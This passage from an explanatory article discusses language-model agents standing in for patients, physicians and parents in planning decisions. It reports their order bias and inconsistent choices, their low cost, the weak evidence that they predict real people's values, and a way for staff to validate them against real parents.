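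In the second setting, agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. One plan in each pair had shorter waits and the other needed fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Each agent saw every pair in both orders. The agents chose the same plan both times for only 19% to 26% of the pairs with the smaller of two models, and for 29% to 61% with the larger. Both models tended to pick whichever plan came first, and the smaller one sometimes did so even when the second plan was better on both counts.

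If a hospital turned such choices into weights, the weights would partly reflect the order in which it asked the questions. Boresta and colleagues used small models from the Qwen family, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, so larger models may well be more consistent. But even a consistent agent could have different priorities from real patients, and the study did not compare agents' priorities with patients'.

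### What a simulated parent can show

Simulated stakeholders are cheap. The San Francisco conversations cost $800 in total, or about 23 cents each. Researchers can also test a new agent on exactly the same stakeholders, which is hardly possible with real parents. Because the researchers wrote the utility functions, they know the best schedule for each stakeholder and can measure how far the agent fell short. A district could use such tests to catch a school's missing starting time before it affected any family.

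These benefits concern the software. When a simulated parent accepts timetable B, that shows B satisfies the priorities a designer or a language model wrote into her description. She cannot mention a bus stop that nobody described. The San Francisco test also had only one stakeholder in each conversation, so it did not show how an agent would handle two parents who want opposite things.

Evidence that models can predict real people's values is limited. In the heart-transplant study, language models that had read people's own explanations predicted their choices no better than a weighted sum did. Hosseini and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which models failed to reproduce the indecision people express about hard cases. A district that relied on simulated parents could therefore mistake a close, uncomfortable choice for a clear one.

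Staff could test the language model's stand-ins for parents before using them to draft questions or look for problems. They would ask some real parents to choose between pairs of timetables, have the model predict those choices from other information about the parents, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple formula. They should show the model each pair in both orders.

Even an inaccurate stand-in might raise a useful objection, because staff can check it. If a simulated Henderson parent had objected to the 7:15 start, someone could have called the school and learned about the three-year-old with the feeding tube. Nobody would have had a reason to call if the simulated parent had accepted that time.
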